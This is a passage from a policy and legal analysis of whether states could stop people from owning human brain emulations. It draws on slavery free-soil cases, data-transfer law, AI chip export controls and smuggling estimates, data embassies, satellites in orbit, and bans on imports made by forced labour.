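The argument from purpose has a gap because the convention sets out what nobody may do to a person but not who counts as a person. Its definition therefore won't settle the question for a judge who doubts that emulations are people. In a criminal trial held soon after the first emulations appear, the narrow reading seems much more likely to win.

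A dispute between governments would be more promising, because only the emulations' liberty would be at stake. The 1956 convention lets any member take a disagreement about its interpretation to the International Court of Justice. If the host country had also joined, a protecting state could ask the court what "person" means without having to arrest anyone. The risk would be considerable, since a defeat would give every permissive jurisdiction a judgment to cite. A careful government might wait until more countries had freed emulations under their own laws.

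### Free soil

Before these treaties, courts had to decide what happened when an owner brought a slave into a country whose law did not support slavery. James Somerset had been a slave in Virginia. His owner, Charles Stewart, brought him to England, where Somerset left him. Stewart had him recaptured and put aboard a ship bound for Jamaica, to be sold there. Somerset's supporters obtained a writ of habeas corpus, which orders whoever is holding a prisoner to justify it to a judge. In *Somerset v. Stewart*, the ship's captain told the Court of King's Bench that Stewart owned Somerset under the law of Virginia.

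Lord Mansfield heard the case in 1772. Somerset's lawyers argued that England's air was "too pure for slaves to breathe in", in the version printed in Teaching Legal History's *Somerset v. Stewart (1772)*. Wiecek's *Somerset* quotes Mansfield's narrow question, which was whether the captain's answer was sufficient. If it was, Somerset must go back, and if not, he must go free. Mansfield decided that only positive law, meaning enacted law, could support slavery. He found no such law supporting it in England and released Somerset.

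Many people took Mansfield's ruling to mean that every slave in England was now free. Mansfield later said he had decided only that an owner could not force a slave to leave the country (Kaufmann 2008), and some owners still did so.

American courts went further. In 1836 the highest court of Massachusetts freed Med, a girl of about six whom a visitor had brought from New Orleans. In 1852 a Virginia couple named Lemmon landed in New York with eight slaves, intending only to change ships on the way to Texas. A judge freed all eight, and the state's highest court upheld the decision in 1860.

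A protecting state's courts could apply the same principle to the assessors. If the firm ran one of them on a computer in the protecting state, even for an afternoon, she would be in the position of Med, and a judge could order the computer's operator to hand over control of her. Foreign ownership would not be a defence. A host whose machines broke down would also risk losing control of its emulations if it sent them to a data centre in a protecting state during repairs.

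A stored file is a harder case, because the person can't object while she isn't running, and no earlier court had to decide whether someone in that state can be held captive. If the law says that she can, anyone who finds a mind file on a server might have to report it, and the government might have to run the file to free her. Otherwise, owners could store files in the protecting state's secure data centres and run them elsewhere.

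Data that merely passes through a country is an even harder case. The Lemmon case suggests that, in principle, even a short stop is enough to free an emulation. But the eight enslaved people in that case spent their first night in a boarding house, where a free black New Yorker learned about them and went to court on their behalf. An encrypted file crosses a country in fragments, each of which spends milliseconds in any one machine, and the companies that carry them cannot tell what they are. In theory the state could free the emulation, but it might never know that she had been there. An owner who was still worried could pay for a route that avoided the country.

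Free-soil rules also had a limit that would matter a great deal to emulations: a person freed by entering one jurisdiction could become a slave again by returning to another. In 1822 a Mrs Allan of Antigua brought her slave Grace James to England. James went back with her the next year, voluntarily according to Auchmuty in *The Slave, Grace (1827)*, but against her will according to Kaufmann. Customs officers in Antigua later seized James on the ground that she had become free, and the case went on appeal to Lord Stowell in London. Stowell disliked slavery, but he ruled that England could not alter the law of other jurisdictions, so James had become a slave again when she landed in Antigua. Law Gazette adds that he was aware of the planters' grievances and of what abolition would cost them.

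For decades, Missouri courts held that a slave who had lived on free soil stayed free after returning to Missouri. They abandoned that rule in 1852, in Dred Scott's case.

If the host country's courts followed Stowell, a free emulation who moved there would become the firm's property again. Unlike Grace James, an emulation could leave a copy at home, who would remain free while the one who travelled would not. The protecting state could adopt Missouri's original rule and declare that anyone it has freed stays free everywhere. Its courts would then treat a seizure abroad as kidnapping, but the state would have the same trouble with extradition as before.

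All of these judges accepted that the slave was a human being, and disagreed only about which country's law governed the slave's status. Under Tennessee's law, an emulation's claim would fail earlier, on the question of whether she is a person. Free-soil rules therefore add little unless a state has already decided that emulations are people. If it has, the rules could free an emulation as soon as her owner ran her there, without a new statute for each case.

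### Reaching data through the company that controls it

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails of a suspect in a drug case. Microsoft stored the emails in a data centre in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States. A trial court agreed with the government, but in 2016 an appeal court sided with Microsoft because Congress had not said that the relevant law applied abroad.

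The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but dismissed it as moot after Congress passed the CLOUD Act that March. The act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the act gives it a specific right to do so only for certain foreign customers and only if the other country has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have.

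A protecting state could pass a similar law for mind files. If the host rented its computers from a cloud company with offices in the protecting state, a court there could order the company to send the assessors home and fine it every day until it did, whichever country the machines were in. If the host owned its machines and had no business in the protecting state, the court would have no one to enforce the order against.

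The CLOUD Act, however, makes companies produce copies. That is enough for a prosecutor who wants to read emails, even if the originals stay in Dublin. For the assessors, it would only create copies who were free at home, while the two hundred abroad kept working. To free those two hundred, the order would have to require the company to pause each one, send her latest state, confirm that it had arrived intact, and only then delete her from the foreign machine. Even this would mean deleting something the state regards as a person, unless moving her data counts as moving her.

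The transfer would also be slow. At the 22 to 67 hours per file estimated earlier for a 100-gigabit line, sending two hundred files one after another would take six to eighteen months. Sending only what had changed since the original scan would be much quicker, if the protecting state already had the original. The company could instead ship between 6,800 and 20,000 drives.

The host's government would probably object. Under European Union law, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data already has no force by itself unless an international agreement supports it. A permissive jurisdiction could copy that rule, and the cloud company would then have to choose which of the two countries to stop operating in.

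### Stopping the file at the border

European law also restricts sending personal data abroad. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may send such data outside the European Economic Area freely if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately. Otherwise the company must use safeguards, such as a standard contract with the recipient, or qualify for one of a few exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2015 and 2020, the European Court of Justice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send data there.

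The GDPR would currently do little for the assessor, because it does not protect the data of people who have died. Until a court accepted that her emulation was a living person, the regulation would most clearly protect her mind file's memories of other people, such as her relatives and the policyholders whose claims she had handled.

A ban on exporting mind files could borrow the structure without this gap. The protecting state would publish a list of countries where emulations are free, and nobody could send a file anywhere else or let anyone elsewhere read it. The restriction on reading matters because files can be opened remotely. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million partly because staff in China could open European users' data, even though TikTok had said it stored the data elsewhere. Recipients on the list would have to promise not to pass the file on, and a country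 that began to allow ownership would lose its place. Members of a club of protecting states would then have something to enforce against one another, and countries outside it would have a reason to join.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the earlier comparison, moving two hundred assessors to a lax country earned their owner an extra $5 million a year, so a €20 million fine would cancel about four years of the gain. But the fine would deter the company only if it expected to be caught, and an encrypted transfer is hard to detect.

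The fines against Meta and TikTok are also a poor guide to files that leave only once. Both companies were continuously sending data abroad or opening it to foreign staff, so a regulator could order them to stop. Such an order comes too late for a mind file once a single copy has left. An export ban would therefore work best on files made after it took effect, especially if the state also kept a register of them and used the hardware locks described earlier. For files that had already left, the state would have to make owning or profiting from them a continuing offence and rely on the directors' citizenship to enforce it.

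An emulation can travel only as data, so a ban on sending mind files to permissive countries would also stop free emulations from visiting them. Human rights treaties give everyone the right to leave any country. An exception for emulations who consent to the transfer, like the consent exception in the GDPR, would respect that right. But officials would face the same doubt as with an escaped copy, because someone might have altered the emulation to make her agree.

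## Whether states could withhold the computing hardware

A mind file that has reached a permissive jurisdiction is only stored data until a host loads it onto a very large computer. A protecting state that failed to keep the assessor's file at home might still prevent the host from getting such a computer. AI policy researchers similarly argue that governments can control AI hardware more easily than AI software, because only a few companies make advanced chips, data centres need conspicuous amounts of electricity, and most computing capacity is in a handful of countries.

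The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results are the best available evidence on whether a state can withhold computing hardware. But those restrictions were meant to slow a military and economic rival, and no government has yet restricted chips to protect the minds that might run on them.

### Who has the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply most of the fast memory these chips need. Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, few enough for a regulator to keep a list of them.

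The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The world had about 20 million units in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table's estimates of where the chips are come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and Europe 2031. Its estimates of who owns them come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a related data page.

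| Place or owner | Share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| Located in the United States (chips since 2022) | 72 percent |
| Located in China (chips since 2022, including Chinese-made ones) | about 10 percent |
| Located in Europe | about 5 percent |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (end of 2025) | 71 percent |
| Owned by Google alone | about 25 percent |
| Owned by Chinese companies, leaving out smuggled chips | just over 5 percent |

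Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The five American companies had 63 percent at the start of 2024.

Most countries have very little suitable computing hardware. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) mapped the data centres of the largest public cloud companies and divided countries into those with chips suited to training AI, those with chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries with no public cloud AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions counted (clusters of large data centres) had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had equipment for training. The 24 are probably a better guide to possible hosts than the 33, because training and emulation both need thousands of chips in constant communication. However, these counts exclude private data centres,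 where an operator might prefer to run emulations.

A government can also have power over a data centre abroad if one of its companies runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. If that share also applies to the 28 percent of the world's computing power located outside the United States, the American government could give orders to the operators of roughly 85 percent of the total. This estimate is crude because it combines two datasets and some of the projects may never open.

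A ban on sales does not affect chips that a host already has, but an order to an American operator in the host's country could cut off computing within hours. The order would also stop the two hundred assessors, so a protecting state would first want the operator to send the assessors' files home.

Small countries may control very little of what is on their soil. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) report that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Switzerland hosts one, whereas Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. They warn that neither kind of connection proves that a government has control. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres, and Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that this exposes sites there to both American and Chinese law.

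### What 10,000 chips could run

If a host in a permissive jurisdiction obtained 10,000 H100s, the number of emulations it could run would depend on how much processing each one needs. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives two figures for this, a thousandfold apart. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁶ signals between neurons a second by a thousand calculations per signal to get 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to match what each region of the brain does. The higher figure agrees with the 2025 estimate given earlier.

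An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them can perform about 2 × 10¹⁹. That is enough to run two emulations at the higher estimate of 10¹⁹ operations a second each, or 2,000 at the lower estimate of 10¹⁶.

This calculation favors the host. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, which may be too coarse for following a neuron's voltage through thousands of tiny steps. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Each H100 also has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the whole cluster has 0.8 petabytes, less than the 1 to 3 petabytes estimated earlier for one emulation.

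| What limits the cluster | Emulations at current estimates | Emulations if the need falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Processing, with 8-bit numbers | 2 | 2,000 |
| Processing, with 32-bit numbers | 0.07 | 67 |
| Memory | 0.3 to 0.8 | 270 to 800 |

The host needs enough of both, so at current estimates it could not run even one emulation at full speed. If both needs fell a thousandfold, it could run 67 emulations with 32-bit numbers, or several hundred if 8-bit numbers were good enough.

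The need for memory is unlikely to fall that far, because a terabyte would provide less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's synapses. Most of the improvement would have to come from chips with more memory, as is already happening. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them could hold one or perhaps two emulations.

The Chinese simulation on 14,012 GPUs mentioned earlier is a rough check on the processing figure. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that its chips had a combined peak of 151 petaflops (1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second). The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and multiplying the peak by that slowdown gives an estimate of 1 to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for real time. The agreement with Kurzweil's higher figure is partly luck, because the chips were often idle.

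By the 8-bit measure, the world's 20 million units could run about 4,000 emulations. The firm's two hundred assessors would therefore need 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and no host could acquire that much unnoticed.

Electricity use would also reveal an operation of that size. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million units need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. But a cluster of 10,000 chips needs only about 10 megawatts, as much as 8,000 American homes, and many factories use more. If the power needed for each emulation fell a thousandfold, a host could run dozens or hundreds of people on a supply that no foreign government would find unusual.

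### American controls in November 2026

The United States requires sellers to get a licence before they send advanced chips to certain countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, this requirement also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can stop a factory in Taiwan from supplying a customer in China.

An interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until January. It restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials think chips are likely to be diverted. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt in those five countries, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

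The larger change restricts renting. Previously, a Chinese company could use restricted chips by paying a data centre in another country for time on them. Sellers now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that change their customers after buying the chips, and it counts the combined computing of sites linked into one system. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners.

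In an earlier clarification, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought chips without licences for 18 months before that, although officials disputed whether the loophole had existed.

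A protecting state with similar power over chips could adapt these rules by refusing chips to any data centre that serves companies owning emulations, and by making cloud companies ask customers whether they own any. The insurance firm could not then escape by creating a foreign subsidiary or renting machines in a third country. But a data centre would find it harder to check whether a customer owns an emulation than where its parent company has its head office, because company registers don't record ownership of emulations. The state would have to rely on the customer's answer or on informers.

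The rule also applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. One emulation at 10¹⁹ operations a second would need about 5,000 H100s, so this threshold would cover every emulation. If an emulation needed only 10¹⁶ operations a second, a data centre could run about 150 without exceeding the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold as emulations needed less computing power, but they would then be supervising many ordinary businesses with a few dozen chips.

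The same November rule kept the controls on chips but repealed the closest thing American law had to a ban on exporting mind files. This was a set of controls that the Biden administration had placed in January 2025 on the weights of some advanced AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them.

### Checking where a chip is

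A licence is of little use if the buyer can move the chips elsewhere after delivery. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes how he and his colleagues studied ways to detect such diversion. They compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and three electronic methods of locating chips. They concluded that only physical inspections and timed signals were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

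The timing method uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply that comes back within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has left, but it is a reason to send an inspector.

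In late 2026, Congress was negotiating a chip security bill as part of the annual defence budget law. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the options include timed signals and inspections (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be unannounced, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. Inspections also take staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely constrained.

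Location checks would help states that protect emulations keep chips out of countries that cannot lawfully buy them. They would not help against a host that had openly bought chips for a building in its own country, because those chips would be at the licensed location.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's.

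Epoch AI's estimate combines two kinds of evidence. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 units went missing or were diverted on the way to lawful buyers. Epoch AI allowed for false allegations and assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it estimated how many sellers were active in China's grey market and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. In one case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

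Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. How much smuggling goes undetected is still uncertain, which is the main reason for Epoch AI's wide range.

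The controls failed to keep advanced chips out of China but probably kept its share of the world total small. This supports the weak version of the claim about permissive jurisdictions, that someone somewhere would own emulations. By the 8-bit measure, 660,000 units could run about 130 emulations at current estimates of the computing each one needs, or 130,000 if that need fell a thousandfold.

The middle version, in which owners hold most emulations, could occur even if a haven had only 3 percent of the world's computing power, because the haven and the protecting states might use their chips differently. If the haven used all of its share for owned emulations, while protecting states used 1 percent of their 97 percent for free emulations and the rest for ordinary AI, owners would hold about three quarters of all emulations. Limiting the haven's share would prevent that outcome only if protecting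 states also ran many emulations.

China is also a much stronger buyer than most havens would be. It has a large technology industry, many willing resellers and a government that does not punish people for selling the restricted chips. A small country would have fewer contacts and would attract attention by importing far more servers than its economy could use, though it might need only a few thousand.

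### As chips get cheaper

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, the computing power sold each quarter would increase a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. Smugglers who kept the same 3 percent share would then have a thousand times as much computing power to sell.

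By the earlier calculation, computing has to become 14,000 times cheaper before an owner can run an insurance assessor for $25,000 a year. Once it does, a host could run 7,000 assessors for what 10,000 chips cost today. Hardware controls would therefore be most effective while almost nobody could afford to own an emulation, and would weaken as owning one became profitable. A copy of an outstanding chip designer could be an exception, since she might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year while still needing a large data centre that governments could find.

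The timing of the first emulation therefore matters. Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. An early arrival would also give governments some years in which each emulation needed a data centre. If the science took another forty years, a host might need only a few racks from the start.

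Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be more destabilising if poor computer security made computing time easy to steal. An owner who could not buy chips might try to use other people's. Thousands of hacked home computers would be useless because the parts of one emulation have to be close together. A large cloud data centre would be suitable, but somebody would probably notice the unauthorised use of several thousand chips.

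### Other suppliers

A host that cannot buy Nvidia chips might buy Chinese ones. In a 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Its chips should also remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of fast memory, because Chinese factories make little of it and American controls restrict imports. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

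By the 8-bit measure, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could run about 176 emulations, slightly fewer than the firm's 200 assessors. China would also want nearly all of these chips for itself.

Comparisons of raw processing power probably understate how useful Huawei's chips would be to a host, since memory and communication are the main limits on simulated brains. Huawei's best 2026 model, at an assumed price of $20,000, moves about as much data to and from memory per dollar as an Nvidia B300 at $40,000. Huawei also links 384 chips into a single fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. A host would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, which could take years, but a profitable host would have a reason to pay for the work.

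Controls can also weaken because governments change their minds. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let China buy Nvidia's H200, a decision McGuire opposed in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Eleven months later the same administration tightened the rules on renting. If the United States can shift this much on what it considers a matter of national security, a state that protects emulations should not expect steadier policy on their behalf, especially when chip companies stand to lose sales.

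### Chips that could be running anything

The chips that run emulations could also be used to forecast the weather, design drugs or answer customers' questions, whereas uranium enriched for a bomb has few other uses. If a state refused to supply chips to any data centre in a permissive country, it would harm hospitals and universities there, and that country's government would complain with some justification. If it instead allowed sales for approved purposes, it would have to know how the chips were used after delivery.

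A cloud company might be able to detect an emulation from its network traffic and power use, which the company can measure without reading a customer's data. An emulation would keep thousands of chips exchanging small messages at very short, regular intervals for months. But nobody has run a human emulation, so it is unclear how well this pattern could distinguish one from a simulation of the atmosphere, and a host could add misleading traffic.

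Protecting states could instead sell only chips that produce the signed software statements described earlier, and require the host to send those statements to an inspector. The inspector would have to either recognise a brain model among thousands of private programs or allow only programs from an approved list. Many lawful customers would refuse to show their software to a foreign government. They might buy Huawei's slower chips instead, which would give Huawei more money to improve them.

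### When the permissive country makes the chips

This assumes the countries that control chips want to protect emulations. If the United States allowed people to own emulations, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power would already be available to owners in one country, and nobody would need to smuggle chips. Washington could also use its licensing powers to protect owners, for example by refusing chips to a country whose courts had seized an American company's emulations.

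In response, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Taiwan chip manufacturing, South Korea memory, and Japan chemicals. In theory, several of them could seriously damage American chip supply. But the Dutch company ASML uses American parts in its lithography machines, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on American military support, so it is hard to imagine these countries taking that risk over emulations in Texas.

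Withholding hardware from a permissive China would be easier. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But a tenth is still far more than the two hundred assessors would need, and China makes some of its own chips. The controls could limit how many owned emulations China had but not reduce the number to zero.

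Withholding hardware would work best against a small or medium-sized country that makes no advanced chips, and only if the United States enforces the export controls or at least does not oppose them. Most countries fit that description, but the United States and China, where an owner would find the most computers, do not.

### Data centres under another country's law

A permissive country with no chips or power stations might also use a data centre in a country that has them. Under a data embassy agreement, one state lets another keep computers on its territory with some of the legal protections of an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia stores copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre so that the state could keep working if an invasion or cyberattack disabled computers in Estonia. Luxembourg's authorities may not search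 or seize the equipment, or enter the Estonian part of the data centre without permission.

The site is still Luxembourg's territory, and the agreement covers a government's own data, not private business. A permissive state would need an agreement with the country where a host's building stood before it could expect other countries to respect the building as an embassy.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something much broader. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment, with three kinds of site:

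- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the centre under the foreign country's law, again with both governments' agreement.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state, whose courts could issue orders about it.

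The second and third kinds would let law and hardware come from different countries. A small state could supply a law allowing ownership, and Saudi Arabia could supply the electricity. The insurance firm could then place its assessors in Saudi Arabia without relying on Saudi courts to recognise its title. The small state would need little besides a legislature, much as Liberia runs a large ship register with few ships of its own.

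Saudi Arabia would still have to approve the arrangement, and could be blamed for it. It would also need chips. The November 2026 rule restored American licence requirements for its country group, among others, so the United States could refuse a licence or attach conditions. The rule on renting depends on where a customer's parent company is based, not on whose law governs the building, so it would still apply to a site under foreign law.

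A protecting state could use the same arrangement to help emulations. If it opened a data centre under its own law in the host's country, an escaping assessor would only need to get across the city. She could also stay close enough to talk to fast emulations there, which she could not do from another continent. The host's government would have to consent, but if it wanted foreign investment, it might agree to a general treaty before anyone thought of using it this way. It would probably try to end the treaty after the first escape.

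### Computers in orbit

A host might also put its computers in space, where no state has territory, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A satellite registered in a permissive jurisdiction would therefore be subject to that jurisdiction's law, as a ship is subject to the law of its flag state.

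Satellite registration is less open than ship registration. Under a 1975 convention, only a launching state may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A permissive state could probably qualify by arranging the launch. But every launching state shares liability for damage the satellite causes, so the country that provided the rocket would have a reason to ask what was on board. American export rules also treat some transfers of a satellite's registration to foreigners as exports, even though the satellite does not move.

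Computing in orbit is at an early stage. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. An emulation using the 20 megawatts estimated earlier would need about 67,000 square metres of solar panels, roughly the area of nine football pitches, and large radiators to remove the heat. If the power requirement fell a thousandfold, the emulation would use 20 kilowatts, about what a large communications satellite already generates.

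A state may not board or disable another state's satellite without permission, and no engineer can enter the satellite to copy an assessor's file on the assessor's behalf. States that protect emulations would have the most influence before launch, through control over the supply of chips and rockets. After launch, they could refuse radio licences to ground stations on their own territory, but the host could send finished decisions to a station in another country and on to the insurers by cable.

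## Whether states could refuse the work of owned emulations

A host in orbit can keep inspectors out, but its assessors' decisions still have to reach an insurer on the ground. A protecting state could act there without the host government's permission. It could forbid insurers to buy work from owned emulations, forbid banks to pay for it, and confiscate any profits that owners brought home.

Several states already refuse goods made by forced labour, which is a similar wrong, but customs officers enforce those laws by stopping shipping containers. The American campaign against offshore gambling sites is a closer match, because the work of emulations would also be delivered over the internet.

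### How the import bans work

The United States has banned imports made by forced labour since 1930, but it seriously enforced the ban only after the law changed in 2015, according to the CSIS study *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, reverses the burden of proof. Customs officers presume that forced labour was used to make anything from Xinjiang, a region of western China where the state pushes Uyghurs and other minorities into assigned jobs. An importer who disagrees must supply "clear and convincing evidence", a standard quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. The presumption also covers goods finished in other countries, and Just Style notes that even a trace of Xinjiang material is enough. By 2025 the government had also listed 144 companies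 whose goods it refuses on the same presumption.

A protecting state would need this kind of presumption because its officials could not question the assessors in the host's building, just as American officials cannot question workers in Xinjiang. It could name the permissive jurisdictions and presume that any emulation work from them was done by an owned emulation until the buyer proved otherwise.

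By August 2025, US customs had stopped 16,755 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion. Holland & Knight (2026) count 17,651 detentions between October 2024 and April 2026 alone, and say customs refused entry to 10,959 (62 percent) of those shipments. The two totals are inconsistent, perhaps because customs now counts each import transaction separately, a change described in GHY International's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard*.

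The European Union's Forced Labour Regulation of 2024 bans the sale and export of products made with forced labour in any country. Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026) notes that it has no exemption for small companies. Sidley's *EU Forced Labor Regulation Moves Toward Implementation* describes the liability as strict, so a company can break the law without being at fault. But the authorities have to establish the forced labour themselves, without an American-style presumption. The European Commission published guidelines in June 2026, but the ban applies only from 14 December 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

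Neither law clearly covers the assessors' work, because both apply to goods. The European guidelines define "product" broadly, but the examples in Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* are things that people manufacture, grow or extract. An emailed decision about a burst pipe is none of these. A protecting state would have to write a new law for services.

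A state that bans imports of work by owned emulations could also press other countries to pass a ban. In July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs on 60 economies for failing to ban imports made by forced labour or to enforce their bans. According to USTR (2026), the American trade office, the tariff is 10 percent for most countries that have a ban or have promised one, and 12.5 percent for most of the others. Ten trading partners had by then agreed in trade deals to adopt bans. The tariffs face a legal challenge led by Democrats, but Hindustan Times' *Trump's Tariffs Put a Spotlight on Forced Labor. It Isn't Going Away* (2026) reports that trading partners are tightening their laws. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, although it took pressure from a very large market. Trade officials are also used to letting information through, and these tariffs exempt "informational materials".

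### What happened to the goods

Many American importers changed suppliers. When customs began stopping vinyl flooring suspected of containing Xinjiang plastic, vinyl flooring imports fell by 48 percent in a year. CSIS also describes a BBC investigation of "Italian" tomato paste, which found Chinese tomatoes in some jars sold in Britain and the European Union but in none of those bought in the United States. A German carmaker found a listed company's part in cars bound for American ports, reported itself to customs and replaced the part.

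Companies seem to have acted more from fear of losing shipments than from conscience. Investors told researchers that legal risk changed companies' behaviour more than reputational damage did. The law's effect therefore depends on continued enforcement. Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, and CSIS warned that companies would check their suppliers less carefully if enforcement stayed weak.

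Goods that America refused often went elsewhere. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45 percent of companies that had a shipment stopped said they re-exported it. Re-exporting is legal, as Anti-Slavery International's *What is the impact of the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* points out. Xinjiang's direct exports to Canada, Britain and the European Union rose by 465 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to *China's Solar Industry Redesigned Itself Around U.S. Forced Labor Law* by the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an advocacy group. Some of that rise probably has causes other than American refusals, since Xinjiang's exports worldwide more than tripled over roughly the same period.

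The largest Chinese makers of solar panels set up separate production lines for the American market, using silicon from outside China, and kept using Xinjiang silicon for other customers. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make solar-grade silicon fell from about 41 percent to 25 percent. But Hoshine, a silicon producer that the United States has blocked since 2021, more than doubled its sales by 2024, and about 90 percent of those sales still came from Xinjiang.

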